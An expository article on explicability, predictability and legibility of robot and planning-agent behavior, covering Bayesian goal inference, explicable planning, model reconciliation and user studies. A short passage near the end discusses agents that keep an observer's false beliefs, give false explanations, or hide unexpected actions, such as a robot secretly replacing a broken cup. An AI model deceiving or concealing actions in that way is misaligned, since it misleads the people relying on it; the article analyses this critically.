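# Explicability, legibility, predictability and transparency: how an observer makes sense of an agent's behavior

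## An agent, an observer and what the observer believes

Explicability, predictability, legibility and transparency describe how the behavior of a robot or software agent appears to someone watching. Roughly, behavior is explicable when it is what the watcher expected, predictable when the watcher can foresee how it will continue, and legible when it reveals the agent's goal. Transparency, in one of its uses, means that the watcher has understood the goal. The four notions come from human-robot interaction and from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. In a typical case, a person and a robot clear a table together. When the robot's arm starts to move, the person has to work out which bottle it is reaching for in order to take the other one.

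An agent acts, and an observer, which may be a person or another system, watches and draws conclusions about the agent's goal or plan. The same arm movement can be clear to one observer and baffling to another because they have different beliefs, and most of the theory is about those beliefs.

### Plans, prefixes and goals

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with a cost and conditions under which the agent can take it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

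An observer rarely sees the whole plan at once. A prefix is the part of the behavior seen so far, and a completion is any continuation of it that reaches the goal. Inference is online if the observer draws conclusions while the behavior is still going on, and offline if the observer waits until it ends. The difference matters because the goal is usually clear by the end, for example once the robot has stopped with its hand around a bottle.

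The goal set contains the goals that the observer considers possible. With two bottles on the table, it has two members. If it has only one member, the observer takes the goal as known. The set can also leave out the agent's actual goal.

Under full observability, the observer sees every action and the state it leads to. Partial observability can take several forms. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010), the observer sees a list of actions with gaps in it, and a plan fits the list if it contains those actions in that order, whatever else happens in between. In other work, the observer can't see certain places. One of the mazes in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) is an open space with three possible goals, where the observer sees only the cells of a single row and has to guess what the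 agent does elsewhere.

### The agent's model and the observer's

An agent plans with its own model of its abilities, the costs of its actions, its starting state and its goal. The observer also has a model of the agent, made up of what the observer believes about these things and about the agent's skill at planning, and the two models may differ. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey that proposes a taxonomy for the field, treats this gap as the central difficulty, because a plan that is best in the agent's model is hard to interpret if the observer's model would have led to a different one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the same line of research, gives the example of a toddler who plays an optimal chess move, which may well surprise us because it does not fit what we believe about toddlers.

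So to be understood, an agent has to plan with an estimate of the observer model as well as its own model. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe this as a second-order theory of mind. The observer's belief about the robot's goal is first-order, and the robot's estimate of that belief is second-order. How the agent should get this estimate depends on the task. For movement through space, Chakraborti and colleagues think it reasonable to assume, without asking people, that they expect short paths. For tasks made up of distinct steps, people's expectations vary much more, and several groups have tried to learn them from human feedback.

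The running example is a robot on a grid, with columns numbered −2 to 3 from left to right and rows 0 to 4 from bottom to top. Coordinates give the column first, and the robot starts at (0,0). It can move only up, left or right, one cell at a time, and each move costs 1. The goal set contains A at (−2,4) and B at (2,4), and the robot's true goal is B. Each goal is six moves away, two sideways and four up. Column 3 is a corridor. A wall, marked ‖ below, separates it from column 2 in rows 1 to 3, so the robot can enter only at the bottom and leave only at the top. The route to B through the corridor takes eight moves: three right, four up and one left.

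| Row | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | | | | B | corridor |
| 3 | | | | | | ‖ corridor |
| 2 | | | | | | ‖ corridor |
| 1 | | | | | | ‖ corridor |
| 0 | | | start | | | corridor |

All of this is in the observer's model. The robot's own model has one difference, which the observer doesn't know about. For this robot, entering a cell above row 0 has a cost of 2 unless the cell is in the corridor, as if thick carpet dragged on its wheels everywhere except in the corridor and along the bottom row. This difference reverses the order of the two routes.

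| Route to B | Moves | Cost in the observer's model | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right along row 0, then up column 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Through the corridor | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The other six-move routes have a cost above 10 because some of their sideways moves are on the carpet. The robot's lowest-cost plan is therefore to take the corridor, which looks to the observer like a two-move detour.

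### From behavior back to the goal

Suppose that the observer does not know which goal the agent has. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal *g* after a prefix:

P(*g* | prefix) ∝ P(prefix | *g*) × P(*g*)

P(*g*) is the probability the observer assigned to goal *g* before the agent moved. P(prefix | *g*) is the probability that an agent with that goal would begin this way. To estimate it, the observer needs some theory of how agents choose actions.

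The obvious assumption, that agents always choose an optimal plan, can fail when an agent strays even slightly. Ramírez and Geffner had made this assumption in earlier work, and they introduce their 2010 paper with a counterexample. An agent on an 11 by 11 grid wanders a little on its way to one of six possible goals. Its path fits no optimal plan for any of them, so an observer who assumes optimality has to rule out all six, including the one the agent then reaches.

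The usual repair is noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent is exponentially less likely to choose a plan the more it costs:

P(plan | *g*) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the plan)

The positive number β controls how strongly the agent favors low-cost plans. The agent picks almost at random when β is near zero and almost always picks the lowest-cost plan when β is large. When β is 1, a plan that costs 2 more than another is about 7.4 times less likely.

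To get from plans to prefixes, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the plans for *g* that begin with the prefix. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, who work with the continuous motion of a robot's hand, replace that intractable sum with its largest term, the cheapest completion. With β written in (they leave it at 1), their result is

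P(*g* | prefix) ∝ P(*g*) × exp(−β [cost so far + cheapest cost from here to *g* − cheapest cost from the start to *g*])

The bracket measures the detour, which is the total cost of reaching *g* if the agent takes the lowest-cost route from now on, minus the lowest cost of reaching *g* from the start. Without the last term, the observer would favor nearby goals just because they are near. The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares them. A goal therefore gains probability relative to another if the prefix has made more progress toward it. A loop that brings the agent no nearer to any goal leaves the probabilities unchanged, however strange it looks.

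For each goal, Ramírez and Geffner instead take the cost of the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and subtract the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does not. In the wandering example, after six steps, this difference is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C. With β at 1 and equal prior probabilities, C is then roughly seven and a half times as probable as A. The method is practical because it needs only two runs of an ordinary, unmodified planning program per goal.

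The two formulas can give different results for a single step. Suppose an agent moves only vertically and horizontally, and its first move is up. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. The move is progress toward all three, so Dragan and Srinivasa's formula doesn't favor any of them. Ramírez and Geffner's favors the goal straight ahead, because an agent with that goal had to go up to avoid a detour, while an agent with either of the other goals could have started sideways without one. Their answer seems better here, and the full sum over plans would favor the same goal. But their formula also keeps only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't, and they acknowledge the resulting error. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, the formula gives those observations a probability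 of one half instead of one quarter.

### The psychology behind the rational observer

The observer in this robotics work goes back to experiments in developmental psychology on whether infants see behavior as directed at goals. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, reported that one-year-olds do. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, summarize the design. Infants watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle, repeatedly, until they were used to it. Then the experimenters removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a straight path, which was new to them. They had apparently come to expect an efficient approach, and jumping was no longer efficient. Csibra and Gergely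 call the underlying rule the principle of rational action. Under this principle, a goal explains an action only if the action appears to be the most justifiable available way to reach that goal in the situation.

A later paper, *'Obsessed with goals'* (Csibra and Gergely, 2007), distinguishes two directions of inference. An observer can reason from action to goal (someone is pouring coffee beans into a grinder, so there will be coffee) or from goal to action (someone wants coffee, so they will fetch water). The evidence alone doesn't settle either inference. A person pouring water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle or measure the water, and there are countless ways to make coffee, including planting a coffee bush. Assuming that the actor is efficient narrows the possibilities enough to make both inferences workable. A known weakness is that an observer who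 doesn't know the actor's constraints will apply this assumption correctly and still get the wrong answer. The observer of the grid robot is in this position because they don't know about the carpet.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into the kind of calculation described above, with the noise applied to each action in turn. They compared the results with human judgments. Sixteen participants watched animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes toward one of three marked goals. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. A model in which the alien has a single goal throughout correlated with the average ratings at 0.82, and one in which the alien may occasionally change goals correlated at 0.97.

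These figures are high, but a crude rule that picks whichever goal the alien's latest step moved toward scored 0.96. In most of the mazes, the theories made similar predictions. The better evidence for inverse planning comes from the few where they differed. In some of these, the alien had walked around a wall even though a gap in it offered a shortcut to goal B, and its latest steps fit A and B equally well. The crude rule rated the two goals about equally likely, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, which makes sense only if they were still taking the ignored shortcut into account.

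The single-goal model's poor fit is awkward for the planning literature, because the formulas of Dragan and Srinivasa and of Ramírez and Geffner assume essentially that observer. The model did even worse offline, when a second group saw the longest path first and then judged what the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. Its correlation with their judgments fell to 0.57, against 0.95 for the model with changeable goals. This probably matters less for an agent that heads more or less steadily for one place, since the models mostly agree there. The participants also had the goals marked for them, so the experiments support the Bayesian account of how people choose within a set of goals but don't show how people arrive at that set.

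### Four words for overlapping ideas

The vocabulary developed piecemeal. Dragan and Srinivasa recount that in robotics, "predictable" meant "expected" and authors seldom defined it, while "legible" was borrowed from handwriting to describe motion that shows what the robot intends. Many assumed that motion with one property would also have the other, and at least one pair of authors included both ideas in their definition of legibility. Dragan and Srinivasa separated the terms by matching legibility to action-to-goal inference and predictability to goal-to-action inference.

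Planning researchers then took up the same questions using their own terms. One group introduced "explicable" plans and used explicability and predictability as two measures of the same thing. Another used "transparent" planning to mean what roboticists already called legibility. Elsewhere in human-robot interaction, "transparency" had a much looser meaning. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers and found that some used the word for the descriptive quality of an interface, while others used it for revealing almost anything hidden about the robot.

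Chakraborti and colleagues set out to sort these terms in 2018 by asking whether each one concerns the agent's plan or its goal, and what the observer already knows. Their taxonomy gives the planning literature usable definitions, though they don't quite match earlier usage. It classifies the early motion-planning work of Dragan and colleagues under predictability, but that work used "predictable motion" to mean motion that matches what an observer expects given the goal, which is very close to the taxonomy's definition of explicability.

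## Explicability: behavior that matches what the observer expects

Explicability concerns how an agent pursues a goal that the observer already takes as known, often because the observer assigned it. Chakraborti and colleagues define it in their taxonomy as how closely the agent's plan matches what the observer expects for that goal. If someone has sent the grid robot to B, the goal set no longer includes A, and only the robot's route can surprise them.

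*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the measure to task planning with the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be the easiest plan for a robot that has trouble moving around, but the people in the room don't know it has this trouble and would see only a robot breaking bulbs.

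### The yes-or-no version and the distance

Under the yes-or-no definition, a plan is explicable if the agent can carry it out and it belongs to the set of plans the observer expects, usually those that are optimal in the observer's model. On the grid, an expected route to B has two moves right and four moves up, in any order. There are 15 such routes, all equally explicable. The corridor is the robot's optimal route, but it is inexplicable because it is two moves too long in the observer's model.

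While the agent is still moving, a prefix of its behavior is explicable if at least one completion makes it an expected plan. As the robot heads for the corridor, its first two moves are explicable because a six-move route can also begin by going right twice. The prefix stops being explicable when the robot enters (3,0), because every route to B through that cell takes at least eight moves.

A yes or no is of little help to an agent that can't carry out any of the expected plans and needs the least surprising alternative. Many researchers therefore measure the distance from the agent's plan to the nearest expected one, and a smaller distance means a more explicable plan. There is no standard distance, and no consensus on which plans an observer expects, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*,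 point out. (They propose to measure explicability by how little the behavior makes the observer suspect that none of their models of the agent is right.)

An agent that wants to be explicable has to weigh this distance against its own costs. Zhang and colleagues look for the plan that minimizes

cost to the agent + α × distance from the expected plan

where α sets how much the agent will pay to match expectations. If the distance is the number of extra moves, the corridor scores 9 + 2α and the best six-move route scores 10, so the robot conforms once α is above 0.5.

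The cost is easy to calculate, but the distance depends on expectations that nobody can inspect directly. Researchers have tried to estimate these expectations from people's labels for individual actions, from ratings combined with measures of how much two plans differ, and from costs in an assumed observer model.

### Learning from labeled actions

Zhang and colleagues assume that people make sense of a plan by labeling its actions with tasks, so that a series of arm movements becomes "picking up the cup." An action is explicable if a person can label it with some task, and a plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that have a label. Zhang and colleagues do not try to write down the observer's model, which may differ from the robot's in arbitrary ways.

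In their example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. A labeler sees the plan one action at a time and can label each action as collecting, storing or observing. At one point, the rover returns to a cell it left one move earlier. The labeler sees no reason for this and leaves the label blank.

Zhang and colleagues train a conditional random field to predict labels for new plans. This statistical model labels the items of a sequence while taking neighboring labels into account. The planner then uses the predicted score to guide its search. The predictions are rough, since in a simulated rover world, where the researchers could calculate the true scores, the predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones.

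In the human study, a physical robot built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to pick up, but they looked just like the light ones, so the robot's lowest-effort plan could seem needlessly long. In one problem, that plan was to leave the heavy block where it was and stack the light ones on top, although moving the heavy block would have taken fewer actions.

The researchers labeled plans for 23 problems by hand and trained their model on them. Thirteen people recruited on campus then watched videos of two plans for each of 8 new problems, one from a planner that minimized cost and one from the explicable planner. The participants labeled the actions and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10.

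| | Cheapest plans | Explicable plans |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a task label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences are statistically significant, but the researchers picked test problems in which plans were likely to look odd, and the only label available was "building tower." The study is good evidence that the planner can avoid moves that don't seem to help with the tower, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary planner would make such moves.

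### Learning from distances between plans

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, start from an explicit observer model, which they build from people's answers to questions or from an expert's knowledge. An ordinary planner can then work out the expected plans, and they compare the robot's plan with the nearest of these using three distances, each between 0 and 1:

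- The action distance is 1 minus the number of actions that the plans share, divided by the number of different actions in the two plans together. It ignores order.
- The causal-link distance is calculated in the same way from links between successive actions, where one action brings about a condition that the next one needs.
- The state-sequence distance compares the states that the two plans have reached after each step and averages the differences. Each step by which one plan is longer counts as a complete mismatch.

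Measuring explicability takes more than one distance between plans because the order of actions can matter a great deal. Suppose a self-driving car changes lanes by switching on its left turn signal and then edging left three times. If it edges left three times before signaling, the action distance between the two plans is zero because they contain the same actions, yet only the plan that starts with the signal is explicable.

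The grid shows how much the distance measures can differ. The corridor and a hesitant route, in which the robot goes right, back left, right twice and then up column 2, both have eight moves. For both, the nearest expected route is the one that goes right twice and then up. If each move between two particular cells counts as a separate action, the results are as follows.

| Measure | Corridor | Hesitant route |
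|---|---|---|
| Extra cost in the observer's model | 2 | 2 |
| Action distance | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Causal-link distance | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| State-sequence distance | 0.75 | 0.88 |

The hesitant route contains every move of the expected one, so the action and causal-link distances are small. But from its second move on, the robot is behind schedule and never in the expected cell at the expected time, which makes its state-sequence distance even larger than the corridor's. We can't determine from the definitions alone which of these distances matters to people, so Kulkarni and colleagues had people mark each action of a plan as explicable or not. They took the share of explicable actions as the plan's score and trained a regression model to predict this score from the three distances.

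Their main study used a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers judged 40 plans, nearly all of which were judged by four drivers each. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave. All 20 agreed, for example, that it should signal before changing lanes. The researchers built the observer model from the majority answers and left out two questions that divided the drivers. The best regression method, which averages many decision trees, explained 90% of the variation in scores. A linear method explained only 54%, so people's judgments don't seem to be a simple weighted sum of the distances.

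The score can rise or fall as a plan unfolds. For example, a car that turns left, parks and only then signals takes two explicable actions followed by an inexplicable one. The planner therefore keeps looking for better plans, within a cost limit, after it finds the first one. On each of 13 new problems, ten participants gave the resulting plans a higher average score than the lowest-cost plans. The explicable plan had a higher cost in seven of the problems and the same cost in the other six.

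In a smaller study, a robot delivered drinks and electronic devices on a tray. An expert supplied the observer model, which put a heavy penalty on carrying a drink and a device together because of the risk of a spill. The regression explained 75% of the variation. Nine participants judged plans for eight new problems and again gave the explicable plans higher scores. The explicable plans were all less efficient for the robot, since it had to make separate trips.

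### The cost gap in a known model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, do without ratings. They assume that the robot has the observer's model and measure explicability by the cost gap:

gap = cost of the plan in the observer's model − lowest cost of reaching the goal in the observer's model

The gap is 0 for the 15 six-move routes and 2 for the corridor. What the robot itself pays doesn't come into it.

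The cost gap fits the idea that observers expect efficient behavior, and under noisy rationality a plan becomes less likely as its gap grows. It also works for any task that a planner can handle, without new labels. But it relies on the assumption that the observer is a perfect planner, and it is based only on a plan's cost. The corridor and the hesitant route have the same gap, although a person might well assume that a robot heading into the corridor has a reason and that one stepping back and forth is broken.

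### Understanding, expecting and wanting

Measures learned from people's judgments are only as reliable as those judgments. Chakraborti and colleagues object in the taxonomy that a person can attach a task to every action of a plan without having expected the plan. This happens in Zhang and colleagues' own example. After the rover picks up a resource, the labeler expects it to go to the storage area, but it sets off in another direction. The labeler decides it must be going to observe something and labels the move accordingly, so an action that surprised them counts as explicable.

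The same thing would happen on the grid. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues treat a move as explicable roughly when it shortens the remaining plan. By this rule, seven of the eight moves in the corridor route are explicable, all except the step into (3,0). The route therefore scores 0.875, even though the observer expected none of its last six moves.

What the method calls explicability is closer to seeing what an action was for than to having expected it. Labelers see only the actions so far, so they can't use the outcome to make sense of earlier moves. They also say which task they think will come next, which does record an expectation, but Zhang and colleagues use that answer for a separate measure they call predictability. The labels in the tower study agreed fairly well with the overall ratings, but this doesn't show that the labels measure expectation, because participants were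 rating how comprehensible the plans were.

Another worry is that people report what they would like a robot to do instead of what they expect it to do. Chakraborti and colleagues think both groups' experiments are noticeably open to this problem. Their example is a robot that vacuums at night. Someone may not want it to vacuum while they sleep, or may not expect anyone to have designed it that way. The car study looks especially vulnerable because its questionnaire asked what the car "should" do, which can refer to a preference or an expectation. Answers about the delivery robot could also reflect preferences, since most people would rather not have a drink next to their electronics.

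Chakraborti and colleagues reply that the distinction may not matter to the algorithm, since the agent has to reason with both its own model and the observer's in either case. This seems right about the search for a plan but not about the data used to train the planner. Suppose the observer expects the grid robot to take a six-move route but would prefer it to use the corridor, where it is out of the way. Observers' ratings of routes are meant to predict surprise, but if this observer rates by preference, a planner trained on those ratings will send the robot through the corridor, which will surprise the observer even though it may please them.

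### Explaining instead of conforming

Sometimes every plan the observer expects is impossible or very inefficient. The agent can then change the observer's expectation instead of its own plan, an approach called model reconciliation. The agent first finds the plan that is best in its own model. It then looks for a set of corrections to the observer's model, all true in its own model, that would make this plan optimal in the observer's model too. The smallest such set is called a minimally complete explanation, and it often leaves many other differences between the models uncorrected.

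After a single correction about the carpet, the observer calculates the same costs as the grid robot and expects it to take the corridor.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati let the agent choose its plan and its explanation together. The plan has to be optimal in the corrected observer model, and among the pairs that satisfy this condition, the agent picks the one that minimizes

number of corrections + λ × extra cost to the agent

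where the extra cost is measured from the agent's own best plan. (They write α for this weight, but it works in the opposite direction to Zhang and colleagues' α.) When λ is 0, the agent chooses whichever plan needs the least explanation. When λ is large, it takes its own best plan and explains as much as necessary. For the grid robot, conforming has a score of λ and explaining has a score of 1, so it conforms if λ is below 1.

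In one of their examples, a Mars rover can take a photograph straight away, but the Martian watching it has an outdated and very cautious idea of what rovers do. The Martian expects the rover to collect and report soil and rock samples first, a plan that takes six actions instead of one. Depending on the problem, the rover might have to correct up to six of the Martian's beliefs to justify its own plan, so collecting the samples may be easier.

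In a more realistic case, a robot explores a damaged building for a commander who has an old map. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot can clear a different passage and report one change to the map. Going through a gap left by a collapsed wall would take less effort, but the robot would then have to report three changes. Even the most explicable plan here needs some explanation, so the robot cannot rely only on matching the commander's expectations.

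The researchers tested this trade-off with 27 participants who played the commander. Each participant saw 12 maps, each with a plan drawn on it, and judged whether the plan was optimal. Participants earned points for correct answers, lost points for wrong ones, and lost a few points whenever they asked for an explanation.

| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
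|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | none |

Full conformity nearly tripled the robot's costs, but participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable. The compromise plans still looked suboptimal on the participants' maps, and people asked about them roughly as often as about the robot's best plans, although the answers were shorter.

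When the plan was explicable, and therefore already optimal on their map, participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati attribute this to a scoring system that rewarded caution and to the effort of checking a plan, since people are not perfect planners. This is a problem for the cost gap as a measure, because observers who can't tell that the gap is zero won't be reassured by it.

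The formula counts only the agent's costs and, as its designers acknowledge, leaves out the effort of following an explanation. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that this effort can be a reason for the agent to do what the observer expects, particularly when the observer is busy with something critical or the explanation has many parts. Sometimes the agent has no way to communicate. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* also reports that the search can be slow, because the planner has to consider many possible observer models. For one bartending problem, the search took 19 seconds with two differences between the models and over an hour and a half with ten.

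A later approach, *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), treats explanations as actions in the plan, each with its own cost. The grid robot would then tell the observer about the carpet and take the corridor if the explanation cost less than 1, the amount it saves by avoiding a six-move route.

### A limit on the cost of conforming

An agent that can't explain itself may have to conform, and if α is large enough in the weighted sum of cost and distance, it will accept almost any cost to match the observer's expectations. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) gives an example of how this could be dangerous. A robot has to hand someone a box and can put it down in either of two places. The person expects it in the nearer place, but there is a cup there that the robot might knock over. The risk is negligible if the cup is empty, but if it has water in it, a spill could cause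 an electric shock, and the person may not have noticed the water.

Their solution is a hard limit in the agent's own model. A policy specifies an action for every state, and its return is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. A policy is acceptable if, from every state, its return in the agent's model is at least a fraction δ of the best possible return. The designer chooses δ, which is above 0 and at most 1. Because the condition covers every state, it still applies if chance events take the agent somewhere unusual. Among the acceptable policies, the method looks for those with the highest return in the observer's model, assuming the observer most expects these.

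Hanni and colleagues prove that their exact search finds all the best acceptable policies, meaning those for which no other acceptable policy does at least as well in every state of the observer's model and better in some. A faster search is guaranteed to find one of them. On a grid of 4 by 5 cells with δ at 0.90, the exact search took about 90 minutes and the faster one took about a second.

The method guarantees a minimum expected return. This makes people safer only if the agent's model is accurate and dangerous behavior has a low return in it, which Hanni and colleagues assume. The strictness of the limit also depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer has to consider them when choosing δ. Suppose that reaching B is worth 100 to the grid robot and that later rewards count in full. The corridor then has a return of 91 and the best six-move route a return of 90, or 98.9% as much.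 A δ of 0.98 allows the robot to conform and a δ of 0.99 does not. If reaching B is worth 1,000, either value allows it to conform, even though the carpet is the same.

In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) extend the approach to agents that learn their behavior, and aim to reduce risk both during and after learning. They set separate limits for safety and task performance, rather than treating low return as a stand-in for danger as the earlier approach did. The safety limit still applies to an average, so a single run can exceed it.

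### The white-lie objection

Even when conforming is safe, it leaves the observer's false belief in place. If the grid robot keeps taking six-move routes, the observer never finds out about the carpet, and every uneventful trip seems to confirm that belief. One could call this a white lie. Kulkarni and colleagues come close to saying so when they suggest, as an extreme case for future work, that a robot could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations or reinforcing them.

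In this literature, however, a white lie usually means a false explanation. In an example from *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), members of a rescue team have to justify a convoluted route to a teammate who has an old map. The true explanation involves several piles of rubble. A simpler explanation, that a door is blocked, would also account for the route but is false. Model reconciliation normally rules out the false explanation because every correction has to be true in the agent's model.

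Explicable behavior doesn't introduce a new falsehood either. The robot does go to B by the route the observer sees, and the route works. That seems a fair answer to the accusation of lying, but the observer's old false belief can still do harm if they rely on it. For example, if the units measure battery charge, someone who thinks a trip uses 6 units when it uses 10 may send the robot out with too little charge.

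A better option is to conform only temporarily. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe a robot that can perform complex new maneuvers after a software update. To avoid alarming its user, it could reveal a few of these at a time and otherwise stick to its old behavior until the user's model of it is up to date. If the robot always conformed, people could never get used to its quirks. For the grid robot, one sentence about the carpet would be enough to update the observer's model, and a six-move route would then look odd instead.

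This defense doesn't cover an agent that seems explicable only because of what it hides. Chakraborti and colleagues note that when the observer can't see everything, an agent can remain explicable by hiding its unexpected actions. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey that leaves open the ethics of untrue explanations, gives the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says the old one was dirty. If the robot replaced the cup while its owner was out and said nothing, its visible behavior would be perfectly explicable.

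## Predictability: behavior whose continuation can be foreseen

All 15 six-move routes to B are equally explicable, so an observer who knows the goal and expects an efficient robot still can't tell which route it will take. Someone who has to cross the same floor needs to know which one. In the planning literature, predictability is how confidently an observer can foresee the rest of an agent's behavior from what it has done so far. In robotics, the word also has an older sense, close to explicability.

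### Predictable in the sense of expected

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, proposed a mathematical model of this older sense, in which predictable motion matches what the observer expects given the goal. Because the observer expects efficiency, the most predictable trajectory is the one with the lowest cost C. This cost stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. Dragan and Srinivasa turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

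predictability = exp(−C)

If C is the number of moves, each six-move route on the grid scores about 0.0025 and the corridor about 0.0003. These scores mean little on their own, because a trip to a more distant goal always scores lower, however direct it is. A six-move route scores exp(2), or about 7.4, times as much as the corridor. The exponent, 2, is the cost gap, which the previous section used as a measure of explicability. For any fixed start and goal, exp(−C) and the cost gap rank trajectories in the same order.

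Sreedharan and colleagues derive the same exponential for explicability. If the observer has a single model of the agent and assumes noisy rationality, the explicability score is proportional to exp(−β × cost). Dragan and Srinivasa also suggest measuring how far a trajectory is from the expected one, and Kulkarni and colleagues later did this with plans and called it explicability. Predictability and explicability differ mostly in emphasis. Planning researchers who study explicability start from a robot whose model differs from the observer's, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa have the robot minimize the observer's cost function directly. They see finding that function for each observer as a key challenge.

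Recent papers still use the older sense of predictability. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the most predictable path as the lowest-cost one to a known goal. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) also use this sense, but they drop the assumption that observer and robot share a cost function. Their score is a trajectory's average log probability per step under a model of human expectations. To build the model, they propose to fit a probability distribution to demonstrations of motion that people would choose or endorse, and then multiply each trajectory's probability by the estimated chance that a person would let it run without intervening.

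This would suit observers who have no well-defined cost function in mind. It also raises again the problem of telling expectations from preferences, since someone may well stop a motion they foresaw but disliked. Pagliarani and colleagues call their estimates proxies and want researchers to check them against reported surprise and how accurately people anticipate the motion.

### Foreseeing the rest of a plan

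When several courses of action are equally expected, an observer can't reliably predict which one the agent will take, even though any of them would match the observer's expectations. Each of the 15 short routes has the highest possible exp(−C) score, but an observer who guesses one of them will be right one time in 15.

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, therefore measure the guess itself. The t-predictability of a plan with T actions is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the others:

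P<sub>t</sub>(plan) = P(actions t+1 to T | start, goal, actions 1 to t)

Under noisy rationality, and if the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, this becomes

P<sub>t</sub>(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the actual remainder) / Σ exp(−β × cost of a possible remainder)

where the sum runs over every way of reaching the goal from the state after t actions. The cost of the first t actions has canceled out.

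When t is 0, the observer has seen nothing and the sum is the same for every plan, so the most predictable plan is the one with the lowest cost. Fisac and colleagues therefore present their measure as a generalization of the older one. Both measures rank the same plan highest at t = 0, but they give it different values because dividing by the sum accounts for competing plans. For example, if 15 routes have the same cost, none can have a probability above 1/15.

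The sum is the hard part of the calculation because the number of possible remainders grows very quickly. But higher-cost remainders contribute exponentially less, so Fisac and colleagues add up only a short list of the lowest-cost ones. For tasks in which a robot has to visit several places in any order, a known search method finds this list without examining every plan. It discards a group of plans once a lower bound on their cost shows that none can make the list. In 270 random layouts, the short list and the full sum gave the same plan 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2. Where they differed, the plan chosen with the short list had on average 99% of the best possible predictability, and 89.5% in the worst case.

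In their taxonomy, Chakraborti and colleagues measure predictability by counting possible completions instead of using a probability. They look for a plan whose prefix leaves the fewest completions in the observer's model. On their account, predictability exists only online, because nothing is left to foresee once the behavior is over. They also classify Zhang and colleagues' next-task labels under predictability.

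For an observer who knows that the grid robot is going to B, the counts are as follows.

| Moves so far | Robot's position | Shortest completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0) | 15 |
| Up, up | (0,2) | 6 |
| Right | (1,0) | 5 |
| Right, right | (2,0) | 1 |
| Right three times, up once | (3,1), inside the corridor | 1 |

The table counts the shortest ways to finish from wherever the robot is, because Chakraborti and colleagues write that the prefix can be arbitrary and even inexplicable as long as the rest is clear. A strict reading of the taxonomy's formula would instead count only completions that make the whole plan one the observer expects. The corridor would then have none for an observer who expects optimal plans, because the robot has already gone too far out of its way.

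Counting completions measures how sure the observer is, but not whether they are right. After two moves right, the only shortest completion is straight up column 2, so the count is 1 even if the robot is about to enter the corridor. Fisac and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it is the probability the observer gives to what the robot actually does next. If the observer expects only shortest completions, the corridor route has a 2-predictability of zero.

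### How an odd opening can help

Because the cost of the first t actions cancels out, a planner that maximizes t-predictability can choose those actions regardless of their cost. It can also change the ending, since it has no fixed message to convey. It therefore searches for an opening and an ending together, so that the ending is easy to guess from the opening.

In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest path begins at target 5. Target 4 is then the obvious next stop, but the order of the other three remains unclear. If the robot takes a less efficient path that begins at target 1, people can be fairly sure that it will go on to 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order.

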